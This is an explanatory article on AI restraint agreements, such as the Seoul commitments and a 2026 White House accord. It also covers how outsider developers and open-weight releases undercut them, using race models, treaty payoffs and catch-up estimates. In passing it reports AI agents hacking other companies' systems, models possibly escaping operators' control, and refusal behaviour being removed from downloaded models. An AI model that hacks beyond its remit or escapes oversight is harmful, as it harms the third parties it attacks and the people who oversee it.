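# AI restraint agreements and advances made by outsiders or released as open weights

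## Which AI restraint agreements exist, and who is outside them?

AI restraint agreements are commitments by companies or states to slow, limit or attach conditions to the development or release of AI models. Governments and developers began making them in 2023, out of concern that strong models might help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or might escape their operators' control. An agreement applies only to those who accept it. A company that never signed can build a model as strong as any signatory's, and any company, signatory or not, can publish a model for anyone to download. By the end of 2026, at least five such agreements existed. Their signatories overlap, but no agreement includes every leading developer.

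### Terms

A *restraint regime* is any set of commitments, voluntary or binding, to slow, limit or condition AI development or release. This includes a one-page pledge to hire an outside auditor, and would include a treaty that capped the computing power of training runs, if one existed. A *member* is a company or state that has accepted the commitments of a given regime. An *outsider* is a developer or state that has not, although it may belong to another regime. These terms don't describe conduct, since a member can break its commitments and an outsider can test its models with great care.

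The *frontier* is the capability level of the strongest AI models existing at a given time. It moves, which makes agreements hard to draft. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies limited the parts about particular models to systems more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Developers have since passed that level with ordinary products, so a threshold that once covered a handful of future models now covers a great many. If drafters instead write "the strongest models of the day", the agreement continues to cover the leading models but stops covering last year's frontier models, which are still as capable as they were.

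A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers sells access to the model, and can monitor how customers use it, refuse requests or switch it off. *Open weights* are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private. According to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026), most leading Chinese models have open weights, while several leading American ones do not.

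*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This lets the developer skip much of the expensive trial and error that went into making the stronger model answer well. A developer that has the stronger model's weights can also train its model to match the probabilities the stronger model assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than a finished answer. But the basic method requires only ordinary paid access, so an outsider can draw on a member's advance even when the member has published nothing and nobody has stolen anything.

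### A rival ahead, and a model in everyone's hands

People often confuse two problems that an agreement faces. The first arises when an outsider's model matches or passes the members' models. The members must then decide whether to keep their limits while a competitor works without them. In that case only a few actors control the new capability, such as a company and perhaps a government behind it, so there is somebody to negotiate with, at least in principle.

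The other problem arises when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, making it available to everyone at once. Any number of people can then hold a copy, nobody can negotiate with all of them, and safeguards that ran on the developer's servers don't apply to those copies.

Advances by outsiders and releases of open weights can happen together or separately. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so the signatories faced a strong outside rival and a downloadable model on the same day. Meta signed at Seoul in May 2024 and was still a member in good standing when it published the weights of Llama 3.1, its strongest model at the time, two months later. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did not sign, and it offered its main Doubao models of 2024 and 2025 only through its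 own services. If one of those models had taken the lead, the signatories would have faced a strong rival, but there would have been no public copies of its model.

Solving the problem of outsiders can leave the problem of open weights unsolved, and vice versa. If ByteDance joined a regime, the members would have one fewer rival outside it, but anyone could still download Llama unless the regime also had a rule on publishing weights. None of the five agreements mapped below forbids publishing weights as such. In the White House commitments of 2023 and again at Seoul, the companies promised to protect "unreleased" weights against theft. Developers could still decide which weights to release, subject at Seoul to a general promise about risks too severe to accept.

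### The agreements and their members

| Agreement | Who has joined | What it restrains | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments (July and September 2023) | Seven companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic; eight more in September | Release without prior safety testing; careless handling of unreleased weights | No |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies at first, including Zhipu, with later additions; not DeepSeek | Development or deployment of models whose severe risks the company cannot mitigate | No |
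| China AI Industry Alliance commitments (December 2024) | Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and reportedly DeepSeek | Release without rigorous testing; weak data and infrastructure security | No |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others; xAI for the safety chapter only; not Meta (position in August 2025) | Sale or release of the most capable models without risk assessment and mitigation | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act behind it is law |
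| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Operation of frontier models without internal controls, outside audit and board oversight | No |

The Biden administration negotiated the 2023 commitments in two rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined in the first. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists the second group as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The companies agreed to test their models before release, share information about risks, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content, but no company promised to refrain from building a model.

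That promise came the following year at the AI summit in Seoul, where the UK government and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen companies from several continents had agreed to safety commitments. Each company undertook to publish a framework for managing severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not sufficiently mitigate them. No other agreement in the table comes as close to requiring companies to stop. The commitment is still weak, because each company decides for itself how much risk is too much and whether its model has reached that point, and no outside body can compel it to stop.

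Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the commitments at Seoul in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of the others a substantial limitation. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further organisations added in an update on 7 February 2025.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a state research academy for telecommunications, released a set of safety commitments signed by seventeen Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among them and finds that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the text in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Signatories are to set up safety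 and risk-management teams, test models rigorously, protect data, secure their infrastructure, become more transparent and support safety research. The entry includes no counterpart to the Seoul promise to withhold a model, but a short summary is weak evidence that the full text has none. AGORA names only Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories, so AI Frontiers is the only source here for DeepSeek's membership.

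Unlike all of these, the European Union's Code of Practice is backed by a statute. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, and requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate and reduce serious dangers as well. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets these duties. A company that refuses, as Meta did in July 2025, still has the duties and must prove compliance in some other way or risk fines of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. No Chinese developer was on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, but the Act applies to any that places a model on the European market. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence has less paperwork but keeps any duties on systemic risk.

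The newest agreement is a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which Donald Trump unveiled at a White House meeting with technology executives on 29 September 2026. It followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended but did not sign.

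Under the accord each company is to set up four layers of control:

- technical monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in particular for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and sees that somebody fixes the faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of both.

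The accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore undergo quite different audits and both comply fully. The companies are to work out standards in regular meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories left open the possibility that governments might later write its measures into law.

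A sixth arrangement, harder to classify than the others, is a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which came out of a White House meeting with the large developers in early August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the administration had not made the rules public and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Without seeing the rules, a smaller developer can hardly tell what it is outside of or what joining would involve.

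### Outside which agreement?

Whether a developer counts as an outsider depends on the agreement. DeepSeek was not party to the Seoul commitments or either White House agreement, so from Washington or London it appeared to have no obligations. Yet within a year of the Seoul summit it had reportedly accepted similar commitments under a Chinese body, and in December 2026 it published its own release policy. American companies have also joined some agreements and not others. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 White House agreement and the Seoul commitments but not the September 2026 accord, which Meta signed after refusing the European Code.

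This is partly reassuring, because if developers in both countries have promised to test for similar dangers, a strong Chinese model has not necessarily gone untested. But separate promises are weaker than a shared agreement. A member of the Seoul group has no standing to ask a member of the Chinese alliance for its test results, and the two groups have no meeting at which they could agree that a capability had become too dangerous to release. The Carnegie Endowment treats voluntary commitments as a possible basis for international consensus, not as a replacement for regulation. Judging by the two texts, the groups have made roughly equal commitments, but nobody has yet combined them into one agreement.

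### No agreement limits the pace

No agreement in force limits the pace of frontier development. None of the five in the table caps the computing power that a company may use, sets a minimum interval between model generations, or obliges a member to wait for anyone. The Seoul promise can stop a particular model, on the developer's own finding that the risk is unacceptable. The other agreements govern how a company tests, documents and supervises its models, and a company can do all of that while building as fast as its money and chips allow. (Some companies have also written clauses into their own safety policies about what they will do if a rival moves first, but those are not agreements with anybody.)

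The slowing that took place in late 2026 was self-imposed. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards, and that OpenAI had said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Amodei went further and proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors and so may advance capabilities faster than people can control. His proposal has no signatories. A company can end a self-imposed delay whenever it chooses, and Liu doubts that such commitments will hold when safety requirements conflict with commercial interests.

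### The US-China dialogue

Most of the developers named above are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two countries could in principle cover most of them. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a formal dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House published a fact sheet with two results: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

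The stated purpose of the dialogue is modest. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the fact sheet: the two countries are to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, added that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for using the channel or what a notification would contain. This is a serious gap, because such a channel is most useful when one side has an accident it would rather hide, and without a definition of an incident, each side can decide that none has occurred.

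Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some details of the programme on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A shared testing method would be useful because each government could judge the other's models by a standard that both accept. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government mentioned the talks on testing methods in its statement, according to Hoje Macau.

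The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced it on American television, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from either side. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit how strong a model either country may train, or how soon.

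The dialogue contains no commitment to slow down, and the American side has said explicitly that it wants none. On the same trip, Trump rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, the day after the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

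## How does an outsider's advance weaken members' restraint?

When Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead, he was repeating the most common objection to restraint, that someone else will make the same advances first if members slow down. An outsider's advance gives members a reason to take fewer precautions, and it shortens the time in which slowing down makes any difference.

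### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the first kind of pressure. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

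A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

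Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values a win over a rival's win by *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster without gaining anything. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

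The risk also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble and the strong ones are careful. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. When it leads by Δ, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to more than Δ below the leader's to win. The leader can make that gamble unattractive by keeping its own safety no higher than Δ/*e*, since any further precautions would give the runner-up a reason to gamble.

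With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility helps. If the two teams with public capabilities halve their enmity, the risk falls from 42 to 23 per cent.

The public case most closely resembles an outsider's advance. At full enmity, a member that leads by Δ = 0.5 can take half of the possible precautions without losing its lead. If an outsider then narrows that lead to 0.2, the member cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though the member's own technology has not changed.

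However, extra teams reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more rivals.

The finding about information complicates the design of a restraint regime, because members who share test results and plans learn to trust each other but also learn how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. They also find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, which suggests that openness works best among developers already on fairly good terms.

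The model leaves out a lot. Its inventors note that enmity might differ between pairs of teams, that teams might have only rough estimates of each other's capability, and that a real race unfolds over time. A larger gap here is that the model's race ends with one winner. Developers have so far released one AI model after another, and a company that came second in the spring could lead in the autumn. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, so it explains why members feel pressure to cut corners but not whether an agreement could hold them back.

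### Why outsiders stay outside

The economist Scott Barrett studied that question for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so a treaty lasts only if keeping it suits them. A treaty passes Barrett's test if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

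Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applied the test to ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Every country benefits from the total reduction in pollution, but each pays for its own share, at a cost that grows with the square of its effort. A country outside the treaty cuts pollution only as far as its own benefit justifies. Members choose the cuts that are best for all members together, so each of them does more as the group grows. The FAO report gives these payoffs:

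| Number of members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

The treaty stops growing at three members. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining, but it already earns 6,200 outside. A member that left would earn 4,600, the same as it earns inside, so it has no reason to leave. All ten countries together earn 57,200 under this treaty and would earn 200,000 if everyone joined. Each country would be far better off in a treaty of ten than in one of three, but it would do better still by staying out while the other nine joined.

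AI outsiders benefit from members' restraint. If an uncontrolled model could harm people everywhere, members who delay a risky model protect outsiders too, even though the outsiders delay nothing. An outsider can also sell what the members are holding back. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes a similar effect called leakage, in which some countries reduce production of ozone-depleting chemicals and the production moves to countries that have not joined. Customers of a delayed AI model could likewise move to an outsider's model, and their money would help pay for the outsider's next one.

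An outsider's advance makes staying in the agreement less worthwhile. As the outsider gets stronger, more of the total danger comes from models that the members don't control, so their restraint achieves less. The three members in the example were exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so any one of them would now gain by leaving. When one member leaves, the remaining members in Barrett's model also reduce their efforts.

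Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where there is most to gain from it. Where the temptation to free-ride is strong, only stiff penalties deter it, but these also hurt the countries that impose them, so nobody quite believes they will be imposed. States can instead sign a broad but shallow treaty, which everyone joins because it requires little. The voluntary AI agreements of 2023 to 2026, which have many signatories and no limit on the pace of development, look rather like such treaties.

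The outlook in Barrett's model is much better with only two countries, because both join an agreement. Barrett warns of a "huge qualitative difference" between games with two players and games with three. If frontier AI is a contest between just the United States and China, the two governments face the easier version of the problem. Each additional state or company that can reach the frontier makes the problem harder.

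Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable number of members in Barrett's model ranges from none to all. Because the countries are identical, the model does not determine which three would join. Its most important limitation for AI is that an outsider gains only by saving money, whereas an AI developer outside a regime may also hope to take the lead and keep it. The race model includes that incentive but has no treaties. A real outsider has both reasons to stay out, which suggests that Barrett's figures understate the difficulty.

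The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may offer members a way out when this happens, because it lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under narrow conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely case would be a non-signatory with a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. A weakness in this argument is that the Convention applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty today can foresee this one. Drafters who want an outsider's advance to release members would be wise to say so in the treaty.

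### How long until outsiders catch up?

The second kind of pressure concerns time. Suppose that members lead by *g* months, meaning that the best outside models match what the members had *g* months ago. Let v_m and v_o be the speeds of members and outsiders, in months of progress per calendar month, so that 1 is the usual pace. The outsiders catch up after

T = g / (v_o − v_m) months.

If members have a four-month lead and stop completely while outsiders continue at full speed, the outsiders catch up in four months. They take eight months if they slow to half speed while members stop, or if they continue at full speed while members slow to half speed. If members slow by only a tenth while outsiders continue at full speed, the lead lasts forty months. An agreement that slowed both sides to the same speed would preserve the members' lead.

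Published measurements of *g* in the formula range from about three months to more than a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its dated list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025.

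Epoch AI also compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Although many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, this average is compatible with the four-month lag for open-weight models because the two figures cover different periods. The four-month figure covers only the first part of 2026, while the average goes back three years and includes the longest gaps. The average also predates Kimi K3, the strong open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026.

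The lag also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in cyberattack skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

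The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must plan and complete a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall from poor long-range planning as easily as from a lack of hacking skill. It also cautions that its testers probably got slightly less out of the open models than they could have, and that the cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities.

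In October 2026 Epoch AI published its own cyber index, on which the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. That gap is larger than the one AISI reported, but the two institutes used different tests and models, so the difference doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer.

Even on a single test, the number of months a follower trails the leader depends on how one counts. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that models appear at irregular intervals and seldom have equal scores, so an analyst must compare the follower with the leader's model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through the leader's scores. For example, Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.0, and Google's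 Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about eight months behind if we count from GPT-5, or five if we count from Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error on its score, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes both of those models' scores.

The gap between open-weight and closed models can look larger in index points than in months. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported corresponded to 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier rises in jumps, so an open-weight model can match a fairly recent closed model and still be far below the newest one.

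Some claims about the gap can't go into the formula. Stanford University's AI Index, as Business Today (2026) reported, called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, but even a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that in May, ten weeks before Kimi K3 rivalled the top American models on key benchmarks, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei's estimate and Kimi K3's results can both be right, because a model may equal its rivals at ordinary coding and still lag at hacking. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly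 less capable than the best closed American models.

The table puts the main measurements into the formula, on the assumption that members stop completely.

| Comparison | Measured lag | Outsiders at full speed catch up in | Outsiders at half speed catch up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open against closed, general (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| China against US, general (Epoch AI, average since 2023) | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
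| Open against closed, cyber (AISI, July 2026) | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 8–14 months |
| Open against closed, cyber (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |

All these lags are measured from about the time of public release. A member's lead is larger than the table suggests if it has a stronger unreleased model, or if its outside rivals have tuned their models to do well on well-known tests.

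Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans, made similar estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate fits the measured lag between the two countries, with the follower moving at nearly full speed. The estimate of a couple of years is harder to check because the measurements above don't cover how far other countries trail China.

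### Would outsiders slow down too?

The main reply to this arithmetic is that outsiders learn from the leaders, so if the leaders stopped, outsiders would have less to learn and would slow down too. Past lags don't show whether this is right, because a developer that copied everything and one that worked independently at the same pace would both trail the leaders by a roughly constant time.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer in their position can learn from the leaders' models by distillation, copy the leaders' methods, or invent better ones.

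Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, saves a lot of computing. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 per cent. The process needs about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing severalfold but does not eliminate it. It doubts that distillation alone can teach a model to reason in many different settings, because that usually takes large-scale training by trial and error.

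A halt to training would not end distillation, though. A member that stops training new models would presumably still sell its existing ones, and outsiders could keep learning from them until their own models were nearly as good. To end this help sooner, members would also have to restrict access to those models.

Published research and the movement of staff have a similar effect. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less computing power. They benefited partly from knowing that it could be done. Members who stop would provide no new demonstrations of this kind, but outsiders would keep what they had learned from earlier ones. Copying still takes time,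 since even a developer that knew exactly what to do might need three months for a new training run. The leaders also learn from outsiders by reading their papers and studying their open models.

Once outsiders draw level, they have to rely on their own inventions. DeepSeek has produced notable ones, including a cheaper method of training models by trial and error. But Epoch AI attributes most of the major advances, such as reasoning models, to OpenAI and Google, and expects developers with more computing power to invent faster because testing new ideas requires so much of it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is evidence to the contrary. The newsletter Interconnects argued that distillation from closed American models contributed to it "at most to a relatively small degree", and that Moonshot had succeeded by scaling up known ingredients with far fewer resources than its American rivals. Interconnects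 based this judgment on the quality of the finished model rather than on training records, so it is uncertain.

The reply is therefore weak until outsiders catch up, and stronger afterwards. Outsiders who follow a known path and can still buy access to the leaders' models have little reason to slow down before they reach the members' level. After that, they would probably slow. Suppose that members stop with a four-month lead, and that outsiders catch up at full speed and then continue at a third of it. They would draw level after four months and need another year to build a four-month lead. The slowdown would give members longer before they fell seriously behind, but they would still lose first place within months.

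The speeds may also change while members wait. Outsiders who get more chips can speed up quickly. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, roughly as long as the shortest lead in the table. Chip shortages slow outsiders down, and Epoch AI thinks export controls make it unlikely that the gap between the two countries will narrow much in the next two or three years. The leaders may also extend their lead by using their best models to speed up their research. In April 2026 Epoch thought this effect was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected it to grow. A member that agreed not to use its models in this way would give up that advantage and would have to rely on outsiders to do the same.

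### Do outsiders defeat the case for slowing down?

Few people dispute that outsiders would catch up with members who stopped. The disagreement is over how useful a delay of a few months would be, and whether the outsiders could join the agreement before they caught up.

Trump refuses to slow AI development, and Bessent wants to keep America's lead. The race model gives this position some support, because a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. But the lead adds safety only if the leader gives up some of it to take those precautions, so a government unwilling to lose even a month is no safer for being ahead.

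Amodei reached a different conclusion in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and later proposed his speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The formula shows why a speed limit may appeal to someone who worries about outsiders. His May estimate for dangerous cyber capabilities was six to twelve months. Members who stopped would use up their lead in that time, while members who slowed by a quarter would keep it for two to four years if the outsiders' speed stayed the same. But members who only slowed would also reach the dangerous capabilities sooner than if they had stopped.

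The usefulness of a short delay depends on the danger. AISI describes open models' lag in cyber capabilities as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before open models can exploit them. Four to seven months is enough for much of that work, if defenders do it. It is much too short for the problem that concerns Scher and colleagues, who believe that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI reliably share human aims and that finding out may take decades.

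They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt must cover every country because others will carry on if only the cautious stop. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and expect it to bring in nearly all other states through shared benefits and, where necessary, sanctions. They admit that the plan would give up America's technological lead and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

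Barrett's example of ten countries, in which seven stay out, suggests that such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Scher and colleagues expect other governments to sign once they understand the risks better. If governments came to believe that anyone's superintelligence would probably kill everyone, an outsider would gain nothing by continuing to develop it, and Barrett's payoffs would no longer apply. A government that thinks the danger is small, or trusts its own laboratories to avoid it, would still have the usual reasons to stay out.

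## What changes when the advance is released as open weights?

An outsider that later joins a restraint regime can apply the rules to its next model and to any earlier model that still runs only on its own servers, but not to weights it has already published. Everyone keeps access to the capabilities those weights provide, so a later agreement can restrain only capabilities beyond them.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

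In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access by nationality to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no practical way to enforce such a rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Access returned on 1 July. As Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, a developer can't switch off a model once its weights are public.

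ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out cyberattacks, shows how hard it is to recall a file after release. Its author withdrew the code on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. Copies and a commercial edition kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). ARTEX is ordinary software and much smaller than a large model's weights, but a developer trying to withdraw open weights would face the same problem, because other people would already have copies.

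Publishing the weights also gives everyone access on the same day, so defenders get a head start only if the developer gave them the model privately beforehand.

If someone discovers a dangerous use of a hosted model, the developer can close the accounts involved and change the model for every user at once. A developer that has published the weights can only offer a corrected version, which an attacker has no reason to install. The safeguards are also weaker, because the download doesn't include the filters on the developer's servers. It does include the model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests, but users can modify the model to remove that habit, as Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove.

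### Why a limit on training runs does not reach a download

A restraint regime could limit large training runs, which need big data centres that inspectors have some chance of finding. But as Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) points out, these limits can't control model files that are already on thousands of machines. Running a downloaded model requires no training.

Adapting a model takes some training, but very little. Suppose that a regime requires approval for any run above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* the number of tokens of text. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. If somebody trains it further on 4 billion tokens, roughly the amount needed to distil a reasoning model, the run takes at most

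6 × 744 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10²² operations.

This is less than 1/500 of the limit. The true figure is even lower, because GLM-5.2 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The drafters could count the original training run together with the adaptation, which would formally put the adapted model over the limit. But inspectors would still have to find a small run among many legal ones of the same size. A much lower limit would make every run that small illegal without approval, including much ordinary research. A rule is far easier to apply before publication, when one known developer holds the weights.

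Publication also makes it cheaper to compete. A developer that cannot afford to train such a model from scratch can start from the published one and spend its money on improving it. If the agreement limits only large training runs, every member can do this without breaking it, and outsiders can do it too.

### What stays with the developer

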